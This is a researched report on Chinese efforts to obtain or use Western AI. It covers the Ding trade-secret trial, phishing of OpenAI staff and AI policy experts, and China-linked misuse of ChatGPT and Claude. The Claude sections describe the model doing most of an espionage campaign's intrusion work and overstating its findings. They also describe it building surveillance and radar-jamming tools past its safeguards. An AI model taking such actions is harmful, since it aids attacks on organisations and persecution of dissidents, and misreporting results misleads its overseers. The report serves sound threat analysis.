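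On 29 June Chhabria refused to acquit Ding of theft or order a new trial, but put off his decision on espionage, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On 20 August he ruled that no rational jury could find beyond a reasonable doubt that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government.

In acquitting Ding of economic espionage, Judge Chhabria wrote that nothing at the trial tied the people Ding worked with in China to the state, according to a passage quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). There was also no sign that Ding meant to give trade secrets to an official. The evidence suggested only that, by the last months of 2023, Ding had "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". Miller's *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage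 after US jury conviction* (2026) reports that Chhabria called the case a "rare criminal trial" in which the government had won a conviction without enough evidence on one element.

He also considered Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. In *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, defence lawyers Adams and Brown (2026) argue that the ruling shows a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof of intent. Prosecutors had to convince the jury that a plan visible in autumn 2023 had existed since the previous year, and careful preparation would have made that easier to believe.

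Some of the coverage made the ruling sound broader than it was. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* attributes the result to a failure to prove that Ding "was working for China", and Law360 refers to collusion with the Chinese government. Either would have been good evidence of intent, but the law requires neither, and what the prosecutors failed to prove should have been easier to establish.

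### The prosecutors' best reply

At the May hearing, prosecutor Casey Boome said a rational juror could believe Ding already had in mind what he later did, and that it would be "remarkable" to hold otherwise. People do not usually spend a year secretly copying chip designs without some idea of how they will use them. Ding's plans, when they became visible, included state customers. Without another explanation, a juror might reasonably infer that he already had those plans while he was copying.

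This argument has some merit, since intentions rarely leave a dated record and jurors may infer an earlier state of mind from later conduct. But Ding had another plan when the uploads began. The company courting him then was Rongshu, whose chief executive was still presenting him to investors as chief technology officer on 17 April 2023. In June Boome argued that Ding might have conceived the plan to work with state bodies as early as May 2022. But the plan the prosecutors described was for Zhisuan, which he was only starting to set up in early 2023. A motive of private gain accounts for his conduct throughout the period, including his later pitches to government customers.

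The prosecutors also argued that the uploads and the download were different means of committing the same crime. The law partly supports this, because it covers taking a secret, downloading it, and knowingly possessing a stolen one. Ding still had the files in the autumn of 2023, when he was looking for state customers. A charge that he possessed stolen secrets in December 2023, intending to use them for a state-controlled client, would have avoided the five-month gap. But the period charged in all seven espionage counts ended in April, and prosecutors never argued the case that way to the jury.

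Better-drafted charges might therefore well have succeeded on the same facts. Prosecutors would have had to overcome Chhabria's doubt that wanting to sell to a government is the same as wanting to benefit it, although in June 2025 he had accepted that providing services to government bodies could be enough.

The acquittal is not evidence about what the Chinese government wanted, because Chhabria was deciding only one engineer's state of mind up to April 2023. Six years earlier, the State Council had publicly called for better computing infrastructure, and a company that could copy Google's would have interested many officials. The two state-controlled entities may have wanted a supercomputer from Zhisuan without knowing or caring where the design came from. If the venture had succeeded, the state could have gained Google's technology as an ordinary customer, without having directed anything.

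### The sentence and the sanctions

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that he was also fined $2,500, while Business Today reports a fine of $25,000. The lower figure is somewhat more likely because Miller covers the courts for a specialist legal news service, but only the court's written judgment could settle which is correct.

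Each theft count carried a maximum sentence of ten years. For comparison, Chenguang Gong, an engineer in California, received 46 months in prison and a $100,000 fine after pleading guilty to one count of trade secret theft, according to the Justice Department. He had taken technology for detecting missile launches and helping fighter planes evade missiles, which probably explains much of the difference.

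On 19 October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with Ding. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) lists them as Zhisuan, the MiraclePlus management company, two MiraclePlus venture funds and a partnership wholly owned by the first fund. Rongshu is not among them. The sanctions bar Americans from investing in the five or buying significant amounts of their shares or debt, but do not freeze their assets.

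Their legal basis is the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which covers foreigners who engage in, support or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. The State Department first used it in February 2026 against a Russian broker and two companies, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). Like section 1832, the act does not require a foreign government's involvement, so the department could act despite the acquittal.

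A start-up and its investors are commercial bodies, so the sanctions add nothing to the evidence of state direction. The case against the investors is less clear than the case against Zhisuan. MiraclePlus took its stake seven months after the charged copying ended, and prosecutors did not allege in the indictment that it knew about the files, though it could have stood to benefit from them without knowing.

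Two months after Chhabria's order acquitted Ding of economic espionage, China Money Network still described him as convicted of it. Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, wrote more carefully that Ding had stolen the technology "apparently to benefit Chinese firms".

Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Prosecutors may also appeal an acquittal of this kind, because a higher court could restore the jury's verdict without a second trial.

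### What proof of direction looks like

The evidence is different when the state is behind an attempt, as the case of Xu Yanjun, the intelligence officer McCallum cited in London, shows. Xu was a deputy division director in the MSS's office for Jiangsu province. According to the Justice Department's account of his trial, from at least 2013 he used false names and invited foreign aviation experts to China, supposedly to give university lectures.

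In 2017 one of them, an engineer at GE Aviation, spoke at a university in Nanjing. His hosts paid his expenses and a fee. The FBI found out and persuaded him to cooperate. Early in 2018 Xu asked him for specifications and details of GE's design process, then for a list of the files on his work laptop, and explained how to produce it. The two arranged to meet in Europe, where Belgian police arrested Xu in April 2018. A jury in Cincinnati convicted Xu in 2021 of conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage and steal trade secrets, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years.

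In Xu's case, the jury saw evidence that a government employee had chosen a target, paid for his trip and asked for particular information. Xu made his requests before the planned handover, so nobody had to infer the purpose of the theft from later events. The state directed the attempt, even though the FBI controlled what Xu received. Ding, by contrast, obtained the files he wanted, but no official is known to have asked for them.

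The conviction of Walter Liew, who sold DuPont's pigment process to Chinese state-owned companies, falls between the two. A federal appeals court upheld it in May 2017, according to Dechert's *Ninth Circuit Affirms First Federal Criminal Jury Conviction for Economic Espionage* (2017). Prosecutors have since dropped their case against the buyer, Pangang. Liew was a businessman, not an officer, but he had contracts with state-owned buyers while he was obtaining the secrets, so it was much easier to establish when he intended to benefit them than it was in Ding's case.

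Prosecutors have made equally specific allegations about hacking. In an indictment unrelated to Linwei Ding, the Justice Department accused Ding Xiaoyang and other MSS officers of managing hackers and linguists at the company Hainan Xiandun. Proving this would show that the state directed the hacking, because the officers would have been supervising the people who did the work. It remains an accusation, but unlike the phrase "linked to China", it is specific enough to be confirmed or refuted.

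### Other AI prosecutions

Most of the other recent criminal cases over AI technology concern hardware. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of Super Micro, a server maker, over exports to China, and Taiwanese prosecutors have detained an Nvidia employee in a chip-smuggling inquiry, The Next Web reports. Smuggling cases show that somebody in China is willing to pay others to break the law to get restricted AI equipment. But a smuggled server does not come with the designs needed to make another. The buyer could be an army laboratory or a company that rents out computing power, so it is again unclear whether the state is behind the purchase.

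At a hearing in April 2025, Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case against Ding if it had involved a country other than China, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

Only the espionage counts against Ding depended on China. An earlier case from the same prosecutors' office suggests that an engineer who takes Google's secrets to a rival can expect a theft charge wherever the rival is. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on Google's self-driving cars, downloaded thousands of the company's files before leaving to found a start-up that Uber soon bought. Prosecutors charged him in 2019 with theft of trade secrets. He pleaded guilty to one count and was sentenced to 18 months, about 50% longer than Ding's sentence, but President Trump pardoned him before he served it. Everyone who stood to gain from that theft was in California.

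## Have China-linked agents gone after AI developers and researchers directly?

Linwei Ding took files from the company he worked for, but outsiders have to break in or recruit an insider. In the best-documented attempt to break into a leading AI developer, a China-linked group called SweetSpecter sent deceptive emails to OpenAI's staff in May 2024, but the attempt failed. In most other public cases, either the targets did not develop AI or the accuser did not say the spies were after AI.

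### The emails to OpenAI's staff

Proofpoint, an American email security company, described the campaign that month without naming OpenAI. The sender claimed to be having trouble with an AI tool, asked to be put in touch with "technical personnel" and attached a file that supposedly gave the details. Opening it would have installed a program that let the sender control the computer and copy its data. The emails went to fewer than ten people, all apparently connected to one leading American AI organisation. Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* says such precise phishing is rare.

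OpenAI disclosed in October that it had been targeted. According to *SweetSpecter* (2024), an outside source told the company in May that the group was emailing employees at their work and personal addresses. OpenAI contacted the employees and found that its security systems had blocked the emails before they reached any work accounts. It said the attempts failed but did not say what happened to the emails sent to personal addresses, which an employer's filters do not normally cover. OpenAI's account included a copy of the email supplied by Proofpoint, so the organisation that Proofpoint had left unnamed was almost certainly OpenAI.

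Proofpoint judged that the hackers were likely after non-public information about generative AI. Their request for technical staff supports this. But OpenAI also holds the conversations of a vast number of ChatGPT users, including government officials, and an intelligence service might want those conversations at least as much as the models.

Proofpoint first saw most of the campaign's malware files on 8 May, the same day Reuters reported that the US government was moving to limit Chinese access to generative AI. Proofpoint suggested that such limits might lead hackers to target people with inside knowledge. However, Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the networking company Cisco, found that the internet address used to control the malware had been registered in March. So the hackers had probably begun preparing before the news broke, though they could have been reacting to earlier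 restrictions, such as those on AI chips.

### How firm is the link to China?

Talos had followed the same malware since 2023 and calls the group behind it SneakyChef. All three companies hedged their statements about it.

| Statement about the group | Made by | How certain |
|---|---|---|
| Its operators speak Chinese | Cisco Talos | "Likely", with medium confidence |
| It targeted several foreign ministries and other government bodies | Cisco Talos | Low confidence |
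| It wanted non-public information about generative AI | Proofpoint | "Likely" |
| Its campaigns served a specific state objective | Proofpoint | Could not say so with high confidence |
| It is based in China | OpenAI | "Suspected" |

Talos gave three reasons for thinking the operators spoke Chinese: their language preferences, the malware and the choice of targets. The malware is a modified version of an older program popular with Chinese-speaking hackers. Proofpoint describes the older program as a commodity, meaning hackers can get it without writing it themselves, so its use reduces the number of likely suspects but doesn't identify the operators. The targets are also uncertain, because Talos inferred many of them from the documents the hackers used as decoys.

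Proofpoint found the same language traces in the group's earlier campaigns, but had no further intelligence to strengthen the attribution. OpenAI relied on an assessment from an unnamed "credible source". The three companies' statements may therefore rest on much the same evidence and may not be three independent attributions.

The decoys are better evidence that the group worked for a government. Most were scanned government papers, many related to foreign ministries or embassies, and Talos could not find them on the internet. The hackers had presumably stolen them or obtained them from somebody who had. One appeared to be a circular from Angola's fisheries ministry about a meeting on debt. Neither a criminal gang nor a company trying to catch up in AI would have much use for such papers except as bait, but intelligence services routinely collect them. Proofpoint had also seen the group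 target an American telecoms company, an international media organisation and a South Asian government body. That list looks more like an intelligence service's than a private company's.

But the group's history of spying on governments does not show who asked for the emails to OpenAI. A contractor might have targeted OpenAI on its own initiative, hoping to sell whatever it got. The public evidence establishes that a China-linked group tried to breach an AI developer, and it gives some reason to suspect a state customer. Fortune (2024) reported renewed concern about "bad actors in Beijing", which went further than OpenAI's own description of a suspected China-based group.

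### AI on a hacker's list of search terms

A group that Google calls UNC6508 did steal information, but its known victims were medical researchers. *Public and Private Medical Community Targeted by China-Nexus Threat Actor* (Whitsell, McGuiness and Umair, 2026) describes how the group broke into a North American medical research institution in September 2023 through a server that ran surveys and databases. The hackers collected passwords there for more than a year. One also opened an administrator's account, which they used to set up a rule in the institution's email system that silently sent them a copy of any email matching their search terms.

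In *Chinese-linked hackers targeted U.S.,Canadian research facilities for a year, Google says*, Vicens (2026) reports that there were nearly 150 of these terms. They covered military strategy in the Indo-Pacific, AI, uncrewed vehicles, cyber warfare and medical research, and included the contact details of people in those fields. Several contained spelling mistakes, so Google inferred that a person was maintaining the list by hand.

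One term was chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease that broke out in China's Guangdong province in July 2025, while the hackers were still active. It is hard to think of a private customer who would want research on this disease, papers on uncrewed vehicles and American military plans, though a drug company might want the first and an arms manufacturer the second. The list is therefore much better evidence of a state customer than anything published about SweetSpecter.

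It is weaker evidence about AI. Google listed the hackers' search terms, not the contents of the stolen emails, and a search for AI at a medical school would mostly turn up work on scans and diagnoses. The title of Google's report puts AI first among the kinds of research the group was pursuing, but when Whitsell described the group's aims to Cybersecurity Dive, he mentioned medical research, American defence strategy, and advanced technology such as autonomous defence. The hackers may well have used the same terms on other victims, since Google thought such a broad list might point to targets beyond medicine. If so, some of those victims could be AI laboratories, though Google has not named any.

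Google attributed the campaign to UNC6508 "with high confidence", meaning it was confident that the same group had carried out all this activity. The phrase could easily be misread as a claim about who the group works for. On that question, Whitsell and colleagues wrote that the group's priorities aligned with the interests of the Chinese state and with past state-sponsored espionage.

The group appeared again in coverage of a Google report in September 2026. In *Chinese Hackers Are Running AI Inside Stolen Networks*, Morris writes that a China-linked group, which Google has tracked since 2023, targeted "proprietary AI research" in North America. She does not name the group, but the description matches UNC6508. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) identifies UNC6508 as Google's suspect in a related part of the report. This is almost certainly the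 same case, not a second one.

### Anthropic's name as bait

In February 2026, an AI policy analyst at an American think tank received an email that seemed to come from a senior employee of Anthropic, asking for feedback on the military use of the company's model, Claude. Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) attributes the fake email to TA419, a group it calls "China-aligned".

TA419 tried again in July, posing first as Lynne Parker, a former White House science official, and then as the economist Heidi Crebo-Rediker. Its emails invited experts to join an AI policy committee that did not exist or to contribute to a Senate report on export controls. Anyone who replied received a link to a fake sign-in page, meant to give the hackers access to the victim's account. These details come from Markovic (2026), *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy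 experts*. The hackers used Anthropic's name but did not attack the company.

The hackers approached fewer than ten people, who worked on subjects such as AI regulation and export controls at think tanks, universities and law firms. According to Stan (2026), in *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*, Proofpoint took this as a sign of interest in US policymaking rather than in stealing technology. That seems right, because China's AI companies depend on what Washington lets them buy. An early draft of a new export rule could be very useful to Beijing even though it would contain nothing about how to train a model.

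Proofpoint linked TA419 to China through its malware, servers and choice of targets. Analysts commonly consider targets when attributing attacks, as Talos and Google also did, and this is sensible. But if analysts attribute an attack to China partly because the victim was an AI expert, the attack is not fully independent evidence that China targets AI experts.

### "China Steals AI Capabilities It Can't Build"

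In a June 2026 press release, the security company CrowdStrike (2026) said that China-linked hackers had carried out more than 58 per cent of state-sponsored targeted intrusions against the technology sector. The figure covers April 2025 to March 2026, according to CrowdStrike's podcast.

The figure covers the technology sector as a whole and doesn't show how many of the victims were developing AI. It is also a share rather than a number of attacks, so a drop in North Korean hacking would raise it. It doesn't measure what the intruders took.

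CrowdStrike's analysts were more cautious about the motive, writing in a summary of the same research that the operations "appear to be driven by interest in" technology development and intellectual property. According to eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP*, the company described AI capabilities as likely high-value targets and listed access to the victims' customers as another motive. A spy who breaks into a software supplier to reach the ministries that use its products may have no interest in the supplier's AI.

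CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to choose an alarming title. But it also sees intrusions that few others do, so its data deserve more weight than its headline. The data are good evidence that China-linked groups are the most active state-sponsored intruders in the industry that builds AI. That makes attempts on AI companies more likely, but an outsider can't tell from the 58 per cent figure how many there have been.

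### Approaches to researchers

Intelligence services can also recruit the people who know how a technology works. McCallum told the BBC in October 2023 that Chinese spies had covertly approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online. MI5 is the only source for this figure, which includes everyone the spies contacted, whether or not they agreed to help. There is no separate number for AI researchers. The scale suggests that each message takes little effort to send, so an AI engineer could receive one even if nobody in China had taken a particular interest in their work.

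Burgess described one case in much more detail the same month. According to Stockhead, an Australian financial news site, he said Chinese intelligence had recruited a visiting academic at a prestigious Australian research institution. The academic's handler had supplied money and "a shopping list of intelligence requirements". The academic had given Australian doctoral students research assignments that matched the list, so the students could have ended up working for a foreign intelligence service without knowing it. Burgess said his agency removed the academic from the country "before the harm could be done".

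If the account is accurate, the Chinese state directed this attempt, because an intelligence officer paid a particular person to obtain particular information. Burgess was in a position to know, and he had little reason to invent a case that colleagues in four allied services could ask him about. But he did not name the academic or the institution, and the case ended in an expulsion rather than a trial, so the evidence was not put before a court. He also did not say that the list included AI. A spokesman for China's embassy in Washington dismissed "groundless allegations and smears". The same method would work just as well on an AI laboratory, but this case does not show that anyone has used it on one.

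In May 2025 the *Stanford Review*, a conservative student newspaper, reported that a man calling himself Charles Chen had posed as a Stanford student and contacted several students through social media, nearly all of them women who studied China. Experts who advised one of the women thought he was probably working for the MSS. The newspaper also alleged a wide Chinese effort to gather information at Stanford, which it linked to the university's strength in AI.

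The university responded that it took the threat seriously, was looking into the report and had contacted federal law enforcement. Investigators could check the specific claim about the messages from "Chen" against accounts and phone records, but the woman at the centre of it was researching China, which would interest a Chinese intelligence service even if Stanford had no AI laboratory. The wider allegation does concern AI, but it depends heavily on people whom the newspaper did not name. Some of them may have had good reason to fear for relatives in China. Because they are anonymous, however, outsiders cannot tell whether they were describing a directed effort or students talking about their work with friends and former teachers at home.

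AI researchers feature more clearly in MI5's September 2026 alert about the China General Technology Research Institute, but that alert concerned paid research, not an AI company's secrets.

### No confirmed theft of model weights

As of 5 December 2026, no government or AI developer has publicly confirmed that the Chinese state has stolen the weights of a leading Western model. The September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, concerns the copying of model outputs, not the theft of weights. A theft may still have occurred, since a developer may fail to notice one or choose not to disclose it.

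Other reports from early December concern how easily a state could take the weights. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* story that Anthropic and OpenAI remain vulnerable to Chinese and other state-backed hackers. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below the third of five levels on a RAND scale of how well a developer protects its weights. A company at level three can keep out criminal gangs but cannot reliably stop skilled hackers working for a government.

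If the rating is right, a determined attempt by the MSS would have a fair chance of success, which makes the services' warnings to AI companies more urgent. The rating is not evidence that the MSS has made such an attempt. Anthropic told Reuters that RAND did the assessments without access to the company's systems. Anthropic also said it limits what it discloses about its security to avoid helping attackers, which makes it hard for outsiders to check whether RAND's rating is fair.

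## Does misuse of Western models show a wish to obtain them?

American AI developers have reported that many China-linked users, including hackers, police officers and weapons researchers, abused their models through customer accounts. The reports are good evidence that people working for the Chinese state want to use Western AI. They are much weaker evidence that anyone wants to steal it, since most of these users needed only an account, not a copy of the model, and some could use a Chinese model instead.

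### The first reports

In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI said they had closed the accounts of five hacking groups affiliated with governments. Two were Chinese groups that Microsoft calls Charcoal Typhoon and Salmon Typhoon. Charcoal Typhoon had used OpenAI's models to research companies, debug code and draft text probably intended for phishing. Salmon Typhoon had translated technical papers and looked up public information on intelligence agencies. OpenAI said its models gave such groups only limited extra help. In January 2025 Google said much the same about its model Gemini, which Chinese hackers had used to study targets, write scripts and work out how to get further into networks they had already entered.

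OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), published in October, describes a more specific case. Users writing in Chinese asked ChatGPT for help with malware and with phishing emails that posed as messages from academics or conference organisers. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), a separate page on the case, calls these users technically competent but unsophisticated. For example, they discussed the finer points of an encryption method but then protected their traffic with a single fixed key. ChatGPT made them faster and improved their foreign-language emails, but it gave them no new way to attack anyone.

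OpenAI connected the accounts with two groups that the security companies Proofpoint and Volexity already tracked. At least one ChatGPT account had been registered with an email address that was reportedly used to send phishing messages. OpenAI did not say how confident it was about the state's role, and wrote only that the activity had the hallmarks of operations that serve Chinese intelligence requirements. The targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry, so the hackers may have been using ChatGPT only as a tool for obtaining AI chip technology.

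### Police work and propaganda

Other accounts in the October report belonged to people apparently linked to Chinese government bodies. One user asked for project plans and promotional material for a tool that would search Facebook, YouTube and other platforms for political, ethnic and religious content, supposedly for a government client. Another, whom OpenAI thought likely to be connected to a government entity, asked for a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn when "high-risk" people with Uyghur connections were travelling. OpenAI had described a similar case in February 2025, in which the operators claimed their social media monitoring tool was for the Chinese security forces.

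These users typically asked ChatGPT for plans and sales material, and did not use it to run the surveillance. OpenAI could not confirm that any government body had used the tools, and a company bidding for police work might well exaggerate its official connections. OpenAI thought individuals were using ChatGPT, rather than institutions adopting it on a large scale.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a case with a much firmer link to the state. In mid-October 2025, a user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister later that month. ChatGPT refused, but at the end of October the same user asked it to polish a progress report that was clearly about the same campaign.

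The progress report included a hashtag that OpenAI's investigators found on several platforms from late October, attached to memes about Takaichi. Hardly anyone had seen them. The most popular meme on one art-sharing site had 108 views, and no video on a YouTube channel that used the hashtag had more than four views. The user had also described a fake obituary for a living activist, Jie Lijian, and a website that published dissidents' personal details. The investigators found the website, and VOA's Chinese service had reported on the false rumours of Jie's death in 2023.

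OpenAI did not say how it knew where the user worked, but someone who could name the campaign's hashtag and describe its methods was very probably involved in it. The user also wrote about a wider programme that OpenAI estimates has at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. Those numbers are less certain, because people reporting progress to their superiors have a reason to exaggerate. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) carried a denial from a speaker who was "not familiar with what you mentioned".

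AI itself became the subject of this kind of propaganda in 2026. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts that likely originated in China. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes users who invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. They also asked ChatGPT for code to manage accounts on several platforms. Like the fake emails to AI policy experts, these accounts suggest an interest in American AI policy more than in American models.

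### The espionage campaign that Claude mostly carried out

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its programming tool, to attack about 30 large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them. It disclosed the case that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), assessing "with high confidence" that the hackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group.

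Most of the attacks failed. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions in its full report, and even five would mean that one in six succeeded. But the successes were serious because the victims included major technology companies and government agencies.

Anthropic estimated from the speed, volume and pattern of the requests that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw and exploiting it, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, while the human spent five to twenty minutes. People made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack, such as whether to use stolen passwords and which data to take. They also had to check the results, because Claude sometimes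 reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as secret.

Humans chose the targets, so whether the state was involved depends on whom they were working for, not on how much of the work Claude did. Anthropic did not explain what tied the hackers to the Chinese government. It called the operation well resourced and professionally coordinated, on a scale usually associated with states. It also saw signs that the hackers had passed their access to other teams after collecting the intelligence they wanted. An intelligence service might well work that way, but criminals also hand over access, usually for money.

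Ten months later, Anthropic weakened one of these arguments when it wrote in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that AI had made sophistication an unreliable sign of who is behind an attack. It also called the 2025 campaign "suspected" state-sponsored, which is less definite than its original statement, though the change may only be loose wording.

Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are the internet addresses, file names and other traces that let defenders search their own systems for the same attackers and let other analysts test an attribution. The hackers had relied mostly on common open-source tools, which leave few distinctive traces, but Anthropic could still have listed the servers they used. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected only its description of the attack's speed, from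 "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic's 2026 report listed indicators for several Russian and criminal operations, but not for the Chinese hacking group it described.

The Chinese government denied involvement. Anthropic had seen the accounts and shared its findings with the authorities, so its judgement deserves some weight, but outsiders cannot check it. If the attribution is right, people working for the Chinese state used Claude, an American model, to search for secrets at technology companies. At one company they had it pick out proprietary information from databases. Anthropic did not say that this information concerned AI or that any of the targets were AI developers.

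### Who used Claude in 2026

The 2026 report covers accounts that Anthropic closed between December 2025 and August 2026. Eight of its Chinese cases may be connected to the government, the armed forces or the arms industry.

| What the users did with Claude | Evidence of a link to the state | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked about 50 organisations and looked for unknown software flaws | Collected public military and policy documents that fit state intelligence priorities | Espionage by Chinese speakers, likely in Changsha; no sponsor named |
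| Tried to recruit informants on Uyghur military units in Syria | Singled out people with relatives in Xinjiang, whom only the Chinese authorities could threaten | Contractor for state security (low confidence) |
| Compiled dossiers on Catholic, Tibetan Buddhist, Falun Gong and Taiwanese Christian figures | One user said he was an information security officer for the state | Government-aligned; no confidence level |
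| Reported on petitioners, dissidents and protests abroad | Searched a government surveillance database; wrote a manual for a security bureau | City police and state security bodies; no confidence level |
| Wrote daily briefings on foreign news and dissidents | Recommended measures that only a government could take | Contractor for government clients (medium confidence) |
| Drafted a specification for an anti-torpedo system | Wrote it to win a Chinese defence manufacturer's approval | Tied to the defence industry; no company named |
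| Built software for jamming radar and suppressing air defences, with 12 targets in Taiwan | Account data and flagged content | Researcher linked to institutions including the army's Academy of Military Sciences |
| Studied American microwave weapons and their suppliers | Said he edited an internal defence intelligence publication | "State-grade" methods; no employer named |

Claude saved some of these users a lot of work. According to Anthropic, the religious affairs unit had once needed many teams of analysts, but a single office using AI could now produce thousands of investigations a month. The user looking for informants in Syria knew no Arabic, and Claude wrote his messages in the local dialect and translated the replies. The effect on weapons is less clear. The radar-jamming software went through 12 versions, but Anthropic did not report any use of it outside a simulation.

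The manual is the most revealing item in the table. In it, a local state security bureau wrote up its daily routine for producing briefings with Claude so that the rest of the bureau could follow it. A year earlier, OpenAI had seen only individual users. The written procedure suggests that the bureau had adopted an American model as part of its work, which is good evidence of state interest.

It is less clear whether the Changsha group worked for the state. Two of its members were undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for a hacking job at a Chinese security company. The group had looked for weaknesses in foreign governments' networks, but Anthropic found that it concentrated its hands-on break-ins on victims inside China. Its targets included more than a dozen Chinese companies. Stealing from Chinese companies would be unusual for a foreign intelligence unit, and the pattern would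 also fit ambitious students who hoped to sell what they found or impress an employer.

In other cases, a user's location or nationality is even weaker evidence of a wish to obtain Western models. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, and its motive was plainly money. Some users had not chosen Claude at all. Anthropic found that the Chinese developer Moonshot had been passing some of its customers' requests to Claude without telling them. One of those customers, probably affiliated with the People's Liberation Army, was analysing surveillance footage of a single person and thought it was using Moonshot's own model.

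### How developers work out who is behind an account

A developer can see the email address or phone number behind an account, how the user pays, and when and from which IP address the user connects. Investigators compare these details across accounts to find groups that share servers or payment methods. They also read what the users wrote and look for the results on social media or in other companies' reports.

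In a case from February 2026, ChatGPT users drafted emails offering American officials and policy analysts paid consulting work for a Hong Kong company called Nimbus Hub Consulting. The users wrote to ChatGPT in simplified Chinese characters, which are standard on the mainland, whereas Hong Kong mostly uses traditional ones. They worked mainly during mainland business hours and hid their location with VPNs. From these clues, OpenAI concluded that the accounts likely originated in China. It also concluded that the emails resembled an approach by a foreign intelligence service, but it did not name one.

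None of these clues is decisive on its own. Singapore also uses simplified characters and is in the same time zone as Beijing. Two of the groups that reported on dissidents used the same VPN server, but a commercial VPN has many customers, so this connects them only loosely. Users also lie about themselves. The person designing the anti-torpedo system claimed to be an American defence manufacturer. An admission is more believable when it could get the user banned, as when somebody on an American service says he works for the Chinese state.

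OpenAI has sometimes declined to draw a conclusion. It found Korean-speaking users whose working hours and interests matched those of known North Korean hackers, but made no attribution. When an account in one pro-China campaign posted images also used in another, OpenAI called the overlap "insufficient to conclusively establish a connection". This caution is a reason to take its firmer judgements seriously.

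Developers cannot see what users do outside their services. OpenAI could read the drafts for Nimbus Hub but could not tell whether anyone had sent them. It would not have learned that the campaign against Takaichi had gone ahead if the user had not come back for help with the progress report. In the 2025 espionage case, Anthropic could see what the hackers did with Claude but not what they did with other companies' models. Developers share some information, but none of them can monitor how a Chinese agency uses a model that it runs on its own computers.

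AI companies also catch careless users more easily than careful ones, and they choose which cases to publish. Anthropic said it had picked the most notable and novel ones, so the number of published cases is a poor guide to how often Chinese officials use Western models. The companies also have reasons to emphasise Chinese misuse. In its October 2025 report, OpenAI presented its work against such users as part of building "democratic AI", a theme of its submissions to the American government. Anthropic, however, admitted that Claude had helped one group of Chinese security users over many sessions and that its safeguards had not stopped this. It would probably have left this out if it had wanted only to flatter itself.

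### Would losing access create a motive to steal?

Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so users there have to disguise their location or go through an unauthorised reseller. Their willingness to do this shows real demand. But a banned user who can return with a new account has little need to steal the model.

If the developers shut all these users out, a stolen copy of a model would have two advantages over an account. Nobody could close it, and no American company could read what its owner did with it. The second advantage should matter a good deal to an intelligence service. Anthropic has published a state security bureau's working methods and the outline of a recruitment operation in Syria because the users typed them into an American service. Any agency that read the report would have good reason to want a model on its own machines.

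A replacement for a Western model would not have to be stolen, because Chinese developers publish the weights of capable models. When ChatGPT refused to plan the campaign against Takaichi, the operation apparently went ahead without it, and the user's reports mentioned locally run copies of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. The researcher who built the radar-jamming software already had another model running on an internal network while using Claude. A slightly worse model would be good enough for police reports, translation and propaganda, and breaking into an AI company to get a better one would hardly be worth the risk.

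The motive to obtain a Western model is stronger where having the best model makes a difference, as it may in finding unknown software flaws or designing weapons. A hacking unit that lost access to Claude might find that no Chinese model could do the same work. But the users in these cases had managed with Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no misuse of its more capable Fable and Mythos models, except in one case of copying outputs. This doesn't show that the users would have refused those models, since Mythos is not open to the public and Fable has stronger safeguards.

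The people with the most use for an account are not the best placed to steal a model. A city police unit lacks the skills to break into Anthropic and probably lacks the chips to run a stolen model. The MSS has skilled hackers and may want a model for reasons unrelated to a police unit's reports. Chinese AI companies that query Claude in bulk to train their own models want its abilities as well as its answers, which brings them closer to wanting the model itself.

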